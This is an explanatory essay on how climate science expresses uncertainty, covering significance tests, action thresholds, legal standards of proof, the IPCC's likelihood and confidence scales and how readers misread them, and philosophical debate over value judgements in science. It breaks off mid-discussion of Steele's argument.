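# What counts as a demonstrated risk: probability language in climate science and the demand for proof before action

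## Evidence, error and the threshold for action

Climate scientists state most of their findings in graded terms, such as "very likely" or "medium confidence". Some policymakers, judges and critics want harm to be demonstrated before anyone pays to prevent it. An article in The Conversation describes a common form of this demand, the claim that climate change is not science because it is not proven. The article argues that science never offers proof of that kind, only degrees of support. This is correct, but it leaves open when the evidence for a risk is good enough to act on.

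Many of the graded statements in public debate come from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme created it in 1988. The IPCC says it has 195 member governments and does no research itself. Volunteer experts assess published papers in three working groups, which cover the physical science, the impacts of warming, and ways of limiting it. The sixth round of reports appeared from 2021 to 2023, and a seventh is under way. In December 2026 governments agreed a budget for 2027 but again put off deciding when the new reports will appear, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026).

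### False alarms and missed harms

Anyone who judges a risk on incomplete evidence can make two kinds of error. A false alarm, which statisticians call a type I error, is concluding that an effect or danger is real when it is not. A missed harm, or type II error, is failing to conclude that one is real when it is.

More data can reduce both false alarms and misses, but with a fixed set of data, reducing one makes the other more likely. Suppose a climatologist has sixty years of storm records and must decide how steep a trend has to be before it counts as real. A high cut-off excludes most trends that arose by chance, but also genuine trends that are small or buried in noise. A lower cut-off admits more of both. Researchers usually guard more strictly against false alarms. *Perspective from the Literature on the Role of Expert Judgment* (2018) notes that they typically hold the false-alarm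 rate to 5 per cent and accept a miss rate of 10 or 20 per cent.

The choice of standard of proof can change a scientific conclusion. *Climate scientists set the bar of proof too high* (Lloyd, Oreskes and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2019 assessment of tropical cyclones by Knutson and ten co-authors. Under the conventional standard, which guards against false alarms, the team had low confidence that humans had affected cyclone intensity in any ocean basin. When the team judged by the balance of evidence instead, ten of the 11 members concluded that the strongest cyclones had become detectably more intense since the early 1980s, and eight concluded that human influence had contributed.

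### What a significance test measures

Researchers conventionally guard against false alarms with a significance test. They start from a null hypothesis, usually that there is no effect, and calculate a p-value, the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if the null hypothesis and every other assumption in the analysis were true. If the p-value is 0.05 or less, they call the result statistically significant.

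The statistician Michael Lavine gives a climate example in Sense About Science USA's *Climate Change, Statistical Significance, and Science* (2015). The test uses the natural variation in temperature from decade to decade to find the temperature that only 5 per cent of decades would exceed without climate change. A recent decade at or above that temperature is significant at the 5 per cent level. The same test would also find about five significant decades among the hundred between 1000 BC and the start of the common era. All of these would be false alarms, since humans were not warming the planet then. The 5 per cent is how often the test gives a false alarm when there is no effect to detect, not the share of significant results that are wrong, which in this example is all of them.

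A p-value cannot be the probability that the null hypothesis is true, because its calculation assumes that the null hypothesis is true. The American Statistical Association made this point formally in 2016 in *The ASA Statement on p-Values*, introduced by Wasserstein and Lazar. The 0.05 threshold is a convention. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) traces it to Ronald Fisher, who proposed it as a rough sign that a result deserved further attention. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson instead wanted a rule, fixed in advance, that would limit false alarms over many repetitions. Modern practice mixes the two approaches. Wasserstein and Lazar quote the statistician George Cobb, who explained that 0.05 persists because colleges teach what journals use, and journals use it because colleges taught it.

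The 95 per cent confidence interval has the same limitation. It is the range of effect sizes that a test at the 5 per cent level would not reject. If researchers computed many such intervals from sound models, 95 per cent of them would contain the true value. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) explains that any single published interval either contains the true value or does not. Assigning a 95 per cent probability to that one interval requires further assumptions about which values were plausible beforehand.

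Specialists also misinterpret significance tests and confidence intervals. Lytsy and colleagues reviewed 55 studies covering more than 15,000 students, researchers and professionals. In one study, 80 per cent of methodology instructors answered at least one of six true-or-false questions about a significant result incorrectly. In another, only about 2 per cent of Dutch students and researchers recognised that all six statements about a confidence interval were false.

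The confusion has affected the climate debate. In 2015 the historian of science Naomi Oreskes argued, in *Playing dumb on climate change*, that scientists demand too much before accepting a causal claim. She likened the 95 per cent rule to refusing a bet with a nearly 95 per cent chance of winning. Lavine objected that she had mistaken the significance level for the probability that the warming was a fluke, and he is right about that. *Significance Levels are Made a Whipping Boy on Climate Change Evidence* (2015) points out that critics of significance tests more often say the 5 per cent level is too easy to meet. But Lavine's correction does not affect Oreskes's second argument, that the convention reflects a judgement about which error is worse.

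A p-value above 0.05 does not show that an effect is absent. Greenland and colleagues imagine five studies of the same question, each with a p-value of 0.10. None is significant at the 5 per cent level, so a reader counting significant results might report that all five found no effect. But combining the five p-values with a standard formula gives 0.01.

### From a test result to a probability

Turning a test result into a probability that the effect is real requires two more numbers. One is the test's power, the chance that it will detect a real effect. The other is the prior, the probability before the test that the effect is real. The probability after the test is called the posterior.

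Colquhoun (2014), in *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values*, works through the case of 1,000 candidate drugs, of which one in ten works. At 80 per cent power, the tests pick out 80 of the 100 effective drugs. At the 5 per cent level they also pass 45 of the 900 useless ones. Of the 125 significant results, 80 are genuine, or 64 per cent. If half the drugs work, the tests find 400 real effects and 25 false ones, and the figure rises to 94 per cent. In general:

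posterior = (power × prior) / (power × prior + significance level × (1 − prior))

The same arithmetic gives the probability that an effect is real after a test has failed to find it.

| Prior | Power | Probability the effect is real after a significant result | After a non-significant result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 80% | 94% | 17% |
| 1 in 10 | 80% | 64% | 2% |
| 1 in 2 | 30% | 86% | 42% |
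| 1 in 10 | 30% | 40% | 8% |

The rows with 30 per cent power matter because weak tests are common. *Why Is It so Hard to Do Good Science?* gives that figure as typical of many neuroscience papers. When a weak test finds no effect, it barely lowers a prior probability of 50 per cent.

These figures also cover every result at or below 0.05, including some far below it. A result just under 0.05 is weaker evidence. Colquhoun (2017), in *The reproducibility of research and the misinterpretation of p-values*, calculates that a p-value of exactly 0.05 favours a real effect by odds of about 3 to 1. If a real effect and no effect were equally likely beforehand, the probability of a real effect is then about 75 per cent.

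Much of the argument over significance tests is about the prior. Colquhoun wants a far stricter standard, a p-value of 0.001 or less. *A counterview of 'An investigation of the false discovery rate'* replies that if scientists' hypotheses are right about 55 per cent of the time, only 5 per cent of significant results are false, which is what people assume the usual threshold ensures. Oreskes's remarks about physical mechanism also bear on the prior. Physicists know how carbon dioxide traps heat, so the hypothesis that it has warmed the planet has a high prior. The case for demanding strong proof is best when the prior is low, as with a correlation found by searching hundreds of weather records with no known mechanism.

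### The action threshold

Whether to act depends on how bad each possible error would be, so even a correct posterior is not enough to decide. Let P be the probability that the harm is real, F the loss from a false alarm (acting when there was no danger) and M the loss from a missed harm (failing to act when there was danger). Each loss is measured relative to having made the right choice.

- Acting is a mistake only if the harm is not real, so its expected cost is (1 − P) × F.
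- Doing nothing is a mistake only if the harm is real, so its expected cost is P × M.

Acting is cheaper on average when P × M is greater than (1 − P) × F. Rearranged, this gives the action threshold:

act when P > F / (F + M)

Suppose a sea wall costs £10 million and would prevent £100 million of flood damage if the sea rises as feared. Building it needlessly would waste £10 million, while failing to build it when it was needed would cost the town £90 million, net of the £10 million saved on the wall. The town should therefore build if the probability of flooding is above 10 / (10 + 90), or 10 per cent. Suppose the town initially put that probability at 50 per cent, then commissioned a study with 80 per cent power, which found no significant danger. The probability would still be 17 per cent, so the town should build.

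The threshold for action is F / (F + M), where F is how bad a false alarm would be and M is how bad a missed harm would be. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50 per cent. A demand for 95 per cent probability before acting makes sense only if a false alarm is 19 times as bad as a missed harm. If a missed harm is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold falls to 5 per cent. A measure that would ruin an industry and prevent only minor damage should have to meet a high threshold. But anyone who insists on 95 per cent is judging how bad one error is compared with the other, whether or not they say so.

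The formula predates the climate debate. The legal scholar John Kaplan used it in 1968 to say when a jury should convict, according to MIT OpenCourseWare's notes on his *Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process*. Doctors know it as the Pauker–Kassirer threshold, the probability of disease above which treatment does more good than harm. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) derives it and describes its limits. The formula assumes that no further test is available, so it does not put a value on waiting for better data. It also requires the probability and the stakes to be independent, because otherwise it counts the same harm twice. Few clinicians use it, partly because its thresholds can look implausibly far from those that doctors follow in practice.

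The formula is even harder to apply to climate policy. Estimates of F and M are uncertain, the people harmed by a false alarm are often not the people harmed by a missed risk, and philosophers dispute whether scientists should have any part in weighing the two. In one respect, though, the formula suits climate policy better than it suits a trial, because a government can cut emissions by degrees and judge whether each further cut removes enough risk to justify its cost. The MIT OpenCourseWare notes observe that a court cannot find someone partly liable in proportion to the probability of guilt.

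### Three questions in one word

The word "demonstrated" conflates three questions: whether an effect is real, how large the harm is, and whether the evidence is enough to act on. A critic who says that nobody has demonstrated the harm from rising seas may doubt that the seas are rising, accept the rise but think the harm is small, or accept that the harm is large but think sea walls are a waste of money. Tide-gauge records would resolve the first doubt but do little to resolve the third.

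Statistical significance is only partial evidence that an effect is real, and it does not measure the effect's size. With enough data a trivial effect will produce a tiny p-value, as the ASA statement warns, and with few data a large effect may not produce one below 0.05. Judging size requires an estimate and a range. Deciding whether to act requires a probability and a comparison of the harm from acting needlessly with the harm from failing to act, and people routinely act on evidence that would not satisfy a journal. Penn State's *Standards of Proof and Handling of Uncertainty* quotes the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's point that researchers stop clinical trials early, at p-values well above the usual threshold, when the results are dramatic and delay would seriously harm patients.

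Levi, in *What the Higgs Boson Tells Us About Climate Skeptics*, contrasts climate science with particle physics. Physicists announced the Higgs boson only when the odds of error were, in his words, "less than one in three million". They could wait because their aim was a correct theory and a delay hurt nobody. He argues that climate science exists mainly to help societies manage risk, and that a nine in ten chance of serious harm is ample for that purpose. Levi's "odds of error" is a common misreading of a p-value, but correcting it doesn't undermine his argument, which rests on the harm caused by waiting.

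### Standards and burdens of proof

Courts have long had to act on incomplete evidence. The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be before a court accepts a claim, and the burden of proof determines which side loses if the evidence falls short.

In most civil cases in common-law countries, the claimant must show that the claim is more likely than not to be true. This standard is called the balance of probabilities or, in the United States, the preponderance of the evidence. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt. US courts use an intermediate standard, "clear and convincing evidence", for some weighty civil matters, such as committing a person to hospital against their will. Judges rarely attach numbers to these phrases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism*, theorists who do so suggest more than 50 per cent for the civil standard,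 75 to 80 per cent for the intermediate one and perhaps 95 per cent for the criminal one. Because the standards differ, a defendant can be acquitted of a crime and still lose a civil case over the same act. A jury acquitted O.J. Simpson of murder in 1995, and a victim's family later won a civil suit over the same killing.

The action threshold explains much of this pattern. If convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the threshold for conviction is 90 per cent. In a civil dispute the two errors seem closer in seriousness, because the loss has already happened and somebody must bear it. If the court refuses compensation, the injured party bears it. The formula implies that legal standards should vary with the stakes of each case, but they do not. Ross notes in *The Philosophy of Legal Proof* that the same standard governs war crimes and petty theft.

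Many philosophers also deny that a high probability is enough for a verdict. In a well-known puzzle, a bus injures a woman in a town where one company owns 80 per cent of the buses. The company is probably responsible, but most people think she should not win a lawsuit against it on that figure alone.

Lloyd and colleagues argue that climate scientists hold themselves to a higher standard of proof than civil courts require, and they want the IPCC to routinely use the phrase "more likely than not". The comparison is fair for the IPCC's "very likely", which means a probability of at least 90 per cent. But they also compare the courts' 50 per cent with the 95 per cent significance standard, which is unfair because a hypothesis can pass a significance test and still fail the civil standard. At 80 per cent power, a hypothesis with a prior probability below about 6 per cent is still less likely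 than not after a significant result.

The burden of proof matters more as the standard rises. If those who fear a harm must prove it to 95 per cent, they lose at any lower probability. If those who create the risk must prove to 95 per cent that it is harmless, they lose once the probability of harm exceeds 5 per cent. Between those figures, the outcome depends on who carries the burden. This is one reason the precautionary principle, a family of rules against using uncertainty as a reason for delay, is so disputed. According to an article in Trellis, the side without the burden gets the benefit of the doubt, and so gains by exaggerating or manufacturing doubt, as the tobacco industry did.

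## The IPCC's scale of confidence and likelihood

Comparing a risk with an action threshold requires a probability, and the IPCC gives one in words for many climate risks. It grades findings on two scales. Likelihood terms, such as "very likely", stand for ranges of probability. Confidence levels run from "very low" to "very high" and describe how well the evidence supports a finding, and since 2010 they have had no numbers attached. A finding may have a term from either scale or both, or neither if the IPCC regards it as settled.

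### How the scale developed

In the IPCC's first report, only the working group on physical science graded its uncertainty, using probability statements familiar to climate modellers. The group on impacts added confidence statements in the second report. Richard Moss and Stephen Schneider wrote the first common guidance in 2000, for the third report. According to *Uncertainty* (2022), a chapter in a book on the IPCC edited by Kari De Pryck and Mike Hulme, each team adapted the guidance to the studies it was assessing, and the group on limiting warming did not use it.

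The IPCC's 2005 guidance notes for the fourth report gave authors three scales. One described the amount of evidence and the level of agreement among experts. Another assigned odds to confidence levels: "very high confidence" meant at least a 9 in 10 chance of being correct, "high" about 8 in 10, "medium" about 5 in 10, "low" about 2 in 10 and "very low" less than 1 in 10. The third used likelihood terms much like today's. Authors could therefore describe a probability just above 90 per cent as either "very high confidence" or "very likely", and each working group in effect chose its own approach.

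In a notorious mistake, the fourth report also called the complete melting of the Himalayan glaciers by 2035 "very likely", although the intended date was about three centuries later. In 2010 the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, reviewed the IPCC's procedures and recommended that all three working groups rate evidence and agreement, as the group on limiting warming already did.

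The current rules date from the same year. In *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) based all other ratings on the ratings of evidence and agreement. They kept the likelihood terms but removed the odds from the confidence levels, and told authors not to interpret confidence as a probability. The IPCC used the same note for its sixth report.

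### The procedure

Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it. They suggest that each author write down a judgement before the team discussion. The team then works through four steps.

1. **Rate the evidence** as limited, medium or robust, considering its type, amount, quality and consistency. Types include theory, observations, models and expert judgement. Evidence is usually most robust when several independent lines of good research point the same way.
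2. **Rate the agreement** as low, medium or high.
3. **Assign a confidence level**: very low, low, medium, high or very high. More evidence and more agreement generally mean more confidence, but there is no fixed formula, and different levels are possible for the same pair of ratings. If the evidence is limited and agreement is low, the authors report those two ratings and stop there.
4. **Choose a likelihood term**, if the uncertainty can be expressed as a probability. The probability may come from statistics, models or a survey of experts. Confidence should normally be high or very high by this stage, and the authors then need not print it.

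How a team expresses a finding depends on how much researchers know. If they cannot tell whether a quantity will rise or fall, the team reports only the evidence and the degree of agreement. Knowing the direction or rough size of the change may justify a confidence level, and a well-founded range may justify a likelihood term. If researchers can estimate a full probability distribution, the team should publish it. In every case, the chapter should contain a "traceable account" of how the team reached its judgement. The team may also state a finding as fact when the evidence is overwhelming.

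| Likelihood term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely* | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not* | above 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely* | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

*Additional terms, for use when appropriate.

Most of the ranges overlap, so a finding with a probability of 97 per cent is "likely", "very likely" and "extremely likely". The boundaries are also deliberately fuzzy, so a probability of 65 per cent could count as "likely". "About as likely as not" is an estimate like the others, and authors are not supposed to use it to mean that nobody knows.

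The width of the ranges matters for decisions. The town in the earlier example should build its sea wall if the probability of flooding is above 10 per cent. If the IPCC called the flood "very unlikely", the probability would be at most 10 per cent and the town would not need to build. But "unlikely" covers anything from zero to 33 per cent, so the town would not know whether to build.

### A worked example

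The sixth report's summary for policymakers rates it "virtually certain" that land will continue to warm more than the sea. The sentence gives only the result of the last step, but the earlier steps are easy to reconstruct.

Temperature records show the land warming faster than the sea. Climate models reproduce the difference and project that it will continue. Physics helps to explain it, since land has less water to evaporate than the ocean and so loses less heat that way. These lines of evidence are largely independent and point in the same direction, which makes the evidence robust, and experts do not seriously dispute the conclusion, which makes agreement high. Together these ratings support high or very high confidence. Because researchers can also estimate how probable the outcome is, the IPCC could use a likelihood term, and it chose the strongest one without needing to print the confidence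 level.

When governments went through the summary line by line in 2021, the German delegation asked why the IPCC authors had not stated the pattern as a fact. According to *Uncertainty*, the authors replied that natural variability can be large in the near term or at low levels of warming, so it could hide the pattern for a time.

The same sentence in the summary also gives a size for the difference, with the land "likely" to warm 1.4 to 1.7 times as much as the ocean. It is almost certain that the land will warm more, but there is up to about a one in three chance that the ratio will fall outside that range. "Likely" describes the range, so a critic who objected that the effect itself was only "likely" would be misreading the sentence.

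### The same likelihood with different confidence

Suppose one coin has come up heads 700 times in 1,000 tosses and another seven times in ten. The best simple estimate of the chance of heads on the next toss is about 70 per cent for both, which is "likely" on the IPCC's scale. If the next ten tosses of each coin produce three heads, the estimate for the first coin hardly moves, while the estimate for the second drops to 50 per cent. The initial rating of "likely" therefore has high confidence for the first coin and low confidence for the second.

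In climate science, low confidence usually reflects the quality of the evidence more than the number of observations. A "likely, low confidence" finding might rest on a single model that omits an important process. Mastrandrea and colleagues advise against this combination because a probability should be given only when confidence is at least high.

However, published reports pair likelihood terms with different confidence levels. *Statistical Language Backs Conservatism in Climate-Change Assessments* (Herrando-Pérez, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2019) quotes an example from the fifth report. With very low emissions, warming of more than 2°C by the end of the century was "unlikely (medium confidence)". Warming of more than 4°C was "unlikely (high confidence)" in every scenario except the one with the highest emissions. Both statements put the probability between zero and 33 per cent, but the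 IPCC considered the first more open to revision.

Someone who must decide immediately may make the same choice whether a "likely" finding has high or low confidence. The difference matters more if the decision can wait. New research is more likely to change a low-confidence estimate, so there is more to gain by waiting for it, provided that the delay does little harm. Low confidence is not evidence that the risk is small, because the true probability could as easily be higher than the estimate as lower.

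### How the public reads the terms

The likelihood scale works only if readers know what the words mean, and most do not. The psychologist David Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, summarises a survey he and his colleagues ran in 17 languages, with 25 samples of people and almost 11,000 valid responses. Participants read eight sentences from IPCC reports containing "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely", and estimated the probability each sentence was meant to convey, with a lower and an upper limit. One randomly assigned group saw the sentences as the IPCC printed them, with its table of definitions, and the other saw the numerical range beside each term, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)".

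In every sample, people read the terms as closer to 50 per cent than the IPCC intended. According to Fordham University, where Budescu works, the vast majority put one "very likely" statement at around 70 per cent. Mother Jones' *It Is “Very Likely” That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014) gives the average reading of "very unlikely" as 41 per cent, more than four times the maximum the IPCC allows. A "very likely" finding would comfortably exceed the US courts' "clear and convincing" standard, but someone who read the term as 70 per cent would think the finding fell short.

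Printing the numbers raised the share of estimates within the official range from about 16 to 32 per cent for "very unlikely" and from about 19 to 37 per cent for "very likely". The gains were smaller for the two milder terms. People also distinguished the terms more clearly, and readers of different languages interpreted them more similarly. A table of definitions is evidently not enough, since the group without the printed numbers had one. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty*, had already found that people misread the terms even with the guidelines available.

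Even when the sentence included the official range, about two-thirds of the estimates for the extreme terms fell outside it. This is hard to explain as misunderstanding. Some participants may have given their own opinion of the risk instead of the IPCC's. If so, better wording would do little to change their answers.

The reader's language also matters. *Lost in translation* compares British and Chinese readers and finds that the Chinese readers' interpretations were much further from the IPCC's definitions and varied more. A term can mislead even readers who understand it correctly. Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues (2025), in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, ran eight experiments with 4,150 participants. People inferred less scientific consensus when the researchers described an improbable outcome as "unlikely" than when they described it as having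 "a small probability". The IPCC's scale uses only negative wording, such as "unlikely", for low probabilities.

Budescu would not only print the numbers but also redefine the terms to match ordinary usage. He and his colleagues derived new ranges from what American participants said the words meant in daily life, and tested them on British and Australian responses. About 40 per cent of the estimates fell within the new ranges, compared with 26 per cent for the IPCC's. But some of that improvement comes from widening the extreme categories, so that more estimates fall within them. If "very likely" started at 75 per cent, for example, more people would understand it correctly, but the term would give them less information.

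### How IPCC authors use the scale

IPCC authors themselves often depart from the official definitions. For *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports* (2022), Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues surveyed experts who were working on the sixth round of reports in 2018. They showed each expert "likely" and "very unlikely", paired with either high or medium confidence, and asked what range of probabilities each pair conveyed. They counted an answer as accurate if it lay entirely within the official range.

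| Wording shown to IPCC authors | Answers within the official range |
|---|---|
| Likely, high confidence | 50% |
| Very unlikely, high confidence | 42% |
| Very unlikely, medium confidence | 20% |
| Likely, medium confidence | 18% |

The test was strict, since it counted an answer of 60 to 80 per cent for "likely" as wrong. Nearly half of the 346 people who opened the survey did not give their discipline, and the comparisons between disciplines are based on small groups. Still, the respondents were responsible for using the terms correctly.

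Officially, "medium confidence" does not change the meaning of "likely", but the experts gave wider ranges, closer to 50 per cent, when the two appeared together. This is a sensible way to treat a probability from a source one only half trusts. It also means that, in practice, even specialists take "likely" to mean something weaker than its defined range of 66 to 100 per cent when "medium confidence" follows it.

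The experts also gave confidence levels where the guidance calls for none. Only 12 per cent declined to give one for a finding with low evidence and low agreement. Among physical scientists, 81 per cent said they followed the guidance always or very frequently, compared with 53 per cent of social scientists and 50 per cent of engineers. One respondent asked, "What is the likelihood that mainstream neoclassic economics is right about things?" Questions about human choices and institutions often cannot sensibly be answered with a probability.

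The special reports of 2018 and 2019 show the same unevenness. In the report on 1.5°C of warming, one chapter contained 71 per cent of the likelihood terms used across the chapters, and nearly half of the report's authors from the physical-science group worked on it. Confidence levels made up between 79 and 99 per cent of the graded terms in the reports' summaries. Separate ratings of evidence and agreement were common in the chapters but almost absent from the summaries.

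Findings with low ratings also tended to be left out of the summary. Some authors said in interviews that space was short and that governments wanted to hear what scientists knew, not what they didn't. Leaving out such findings is reasonable for most subjects, but it can hide a poorly understood danger from the people who have to decide about it. For this reason, Mastrandrea and colleagues encourage authors to report improbable outcomes with severe consequences.

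### Whether the wording is too cautious

The IPCC expresses less certainty than readers of its summaries might expect. Herrando-Pérez and colleagues counted 1,979 confidence terms and 1,212 likelihood terms in the fifth report's volume on physical science. In the summary for policymakers, 59 per cent of the confidence ratings were medium or lower, and 58 per cent of the likelihood terms were "likely" or "unlikely". The average confidence level was close to medium. The terms at the ends of the scales never made up more than 8 per cent of the total in any part of the volume.

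They call this "remarkably conservative" and give three reasons. The guidance encourages authors to report uncertainty wherever they find it, the climate system is complicated, and years of attacks on climate science have made scientists wary of being caught in an error, an effect they call seepage.

Their count doesn't show that the authors were too cautious, because it has no benchmark for how confident they should have been. It also leaves out the findings the authors were surest of, because the IPCC states these as facts, without a graded term. For example, the volume stated as a fact that human and natural influences had together added energy to the climate system. It then rated ten separate contributions to that total, four at high or very high confidence and six at medium or low. Counting those ratings makes the subject look uncertain, although nobody on the author team doubted the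 overall result.

Herrando-Pérez and colleagues recognise the problem and propose that the IPCC add a separate grade for factual statements at the top of its scale. This would make it harder to quote the doubtful details as though they cast doubt on the conclusion, but it might also give negotiators another label to dispute. The existing scale was meant to make uncertainty clear, yet it has already been used to demand more proof. *Uncertainty* describes how Saudi Arabia's delegates at the 2021 approval session repeatedly objected to wording that was not on the official scale or had no number attached, which slowed the proceedings and raised doubts about those statements.

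### Criticisms of the design

Critics have long objected to the overlapping ranges. Since "likely" extends to 100 per cent, a reader cannot tell whether the authors think the probability is 70 per cent or 98. Budescu recommends categories that do not overlap, with "likely" perhaps meaning 60 to 85 per cent. The overlap can be defended on the ground that evidence often supports only a minimum. An author who can show that a probability is at least 66 per cent, but not how much higher, can truthfully call the outcome "likely" under the present definition but not under Budescu's. In practice, though, readers will assume that authors choose the strongest term they can justify, and will take "likely" to exclude "very likely". Authors who have a narrower range in mind should print it, as the guidance already recommends.

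The relationship between the two scales causes more confusion. Some authors treat them as interchangeable, using likelihood for findings with numbers and confidence for the rest. Others treat likelihood as the output of a particular analysis and confidence as a judgement of how far to trust that analysis. The IPCC's 2019 report on the oceans and ice states that Arctic sea ice has "very likely" declined in every month of the year since 1979. On the first reading, the report's authors consider this decline at least 90 per cent probable. On the second, that probability comes from a statistical analysis, and the authors' own estimate may differ.

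When authors follow the guidance, the distinction matters little, because they attach a likelihood term only to an analysis they trust. It becomes important when they write "likely" with medium or low confidence. A reader must then decide whether to discount the probability and by how much, and the guidance has no rule for this.

In 2017, Katharine Mach and colleagues, some of whom had helped to write the 2010 note, suggested replacing the confidence levels with five categories of scientific understanding: limited, emerging, medium, divergent and robust. "Divergent" would distinguish a field in which experts disagree from one they have hardly studied, whereas "low confidence" covers both. Richard Bradley, Casey Helgeson and Brian Hill would instead make confidence depend on the width of the range. The same evidence might justify high confidence that the sea will rise by 30 to 120 centimetres,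 but only medium confidence that it will rise by 50 to 80. Decision-makers could then choose a range to suit their stakes. For example, the builder of a nuclear plant could use the wide range, while the owner of a beach hut could use the narrow one.

Another complaint is that the scale gives false precision. A range calculated from climate models holds only if the models are sound, and they may all share the same flaw. Mastrandrea and colleagues acknowledge that experts tend to underestimate this kind of error, and the scale's categories have fuzzy boundaries partly for this reason. IPCC authors also make their own allowances for it. In the fifth report, they called the range covering 90 per cent of the model results for future warming "likely" rather than "very likely". They used judgement rather than calculation to decide the size of that allowance, as they do for many other choices in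 the procedure, and philosophers disagree about whether such judgements can be free of values.

### Whether "likely" findings come true

If the IPCC's probabilities are right, findings that it calls "likely" should prove correct at least two-thirds of the time. The surveys by Budescu and by Kause and colleagues tested what people think the words mean, not how often the findings prove correct. Herrando-Pérez and colleagues counted the ratings but did not compare them with what happened.

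It is hard to check whether findings rated "likely" prove correct as often as the term implies. Many projections concern the end of this century, and others can be tested only if emissions follow a particular path. Findings also depend on one another, so a single mistake about how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide could make dozens of them wrong at once. And because "likely" includes probabilities up to 100 per cent, a perfect record would fit the definition and would show only that the IPCC could have used stronger terms.

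The evidence that Herrando-Pérez and colleagues cite for excessive caution is indirect. One study put warming by the end of the century about 15 per cent higher than the fifth report did, and another put the lower limits for sea-level rise more than 10 centimetres higher. Both compare one forecast with another, so neither shows which forecast is right. The Himalayan error is a clearer failure, but it reveals little about how well the IPCC's authors judge probabilities, because they attached "very likely" to a wrong date that a check of the source would have caught.

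### Plans for the seventh report

In July 2026 the IPCC announced that experts could review the first draft of the seventh report's physical-science volume from August to October. The IPCC's *Background material* (2026), a briefing paper for a workshop in Reading in February, still cites the 2010 note as the source of its confidence statements. Members of the workshop's steering committee wrote the paper, and the Panel has not endorsed it.

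They propose supplementing the note with more detailed guidance for particular kinds of evidence. Their model is GRADE, a system that medical researchers use to rate the certainty of a body of studies. Assessors typically check for bias in the studies, inconsistent results, evidence that bears only indirectly on the question, imprecise estimates, and journals' tendency to publish positive findings. They record each check so that another team can follow it, whereas IPCC authors often reach a confidence level through discussion and explain it in a sentence or two. The committee members would leave the ratings to human experts, citing research in which general-purpose language models tended to be overconfident.

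*Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation* (Miersch et al., 2026) adapts the guidance to studies of what climate policies have achieved. Its framework bases confidence on systematic reviews, which gather and appraise all the relevant studies by a published method, and includes interim steps for subjects that have no such reviews. The framework would help most with questions that have many comparable studies, such as the effect of carbon taxes on emissions. It would be harder to apply to a rare event such as the collapse of an ice sheet, because there are few cases to compare.

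## Whether scientists can report evidence without value judgements

Some philosophers think that an IPCC author choosing between "likely" and "very likely" must judge both the evidence and how bad it would be to get the answer wrong. The second is a value judgement, a view about what matters rather than about what is true. If scientists can't avoid such judgements, then in writing the report they make part of the decision about how much evidence is enough to act on, which politicians and voters would otherwise make alone.

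### Rudner's argument

Values plainly affect science in some ways. Societies decide whether to pay for it, researchers choose which problems to study, and scientists have biases like everyone else. The philosopher Richard Rudner thought these facts proved little, because the choice of a problem comes before the research and a bias is something to correct. He offered a stronger argument in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953):

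1. Part of a scientist's job is to accept or reject hypotheses.
2. No evidence ever completely verifies a hypothesis.
3. A scientist who accepts one must therefore judge that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong is enough depends on how bad, ethically, a mistake would be.
5. Scientists therefore make value judgements as part of their job.

Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk, the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis on incomplete evidence. Rudner's main examples come from factories. We would want very strong evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of poison, but would accept weaker evidence that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. He thought the point applied to all of science. He wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's physicists had been that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they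 thought that was sure enough.

### Jeffrey's reply

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, rejected step 1. He thought scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses and let the people who have to act decide whether to accept them.

Jeffrey's main example is a batch of polio vaccine that, according to tests, has a 99 per cent probability of containing no live virus. That might satisfy a vet who wants to inoculate pet monkeys, but not a doctor who wants to inoculate children. A scientist who simply accepts or rejects the batch will give one of them the wrong answer, and always using the strictest standard would give the wrong answer to everyone with less at stake. Jeffrey argued that the scientist should tell both of them the probability and let each decide. He thought this was even clearer for general scientific laws, because people use them in many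 different decisions.

Rudner had already argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 99 per cent has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 99 per cent, and that accepting this hypothesis also requires a value judgement. Jeffrey replied that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he considered Rudner's objection one of the most serious to his view. He also admitted that his account looked little like ordinary science. Physics textbooks, for example, state Maxwell's equations as laws without giving them a probability.

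Rudner's rejoinder is unconvincing when applied to private belief. Someone can be fairly sure that it will rain without first accepting a hypothesis about how sure she is. But a scientist who publishes a probability has to decide that the figure is good enough for other people to rely on. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* (2012), uses this difference to complete Rudner's rejoinder.

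### When a belief does not fit the scale

Steele also argues that value judgements enter when scientists have to report in a form that doesn't match what they believe. For example, an expert might be assessing whether a region will have more summer droughts over the next decade. She thinks the probability is between 60 and 92 per cent, but she has to choose a term from the IPCC's scale.

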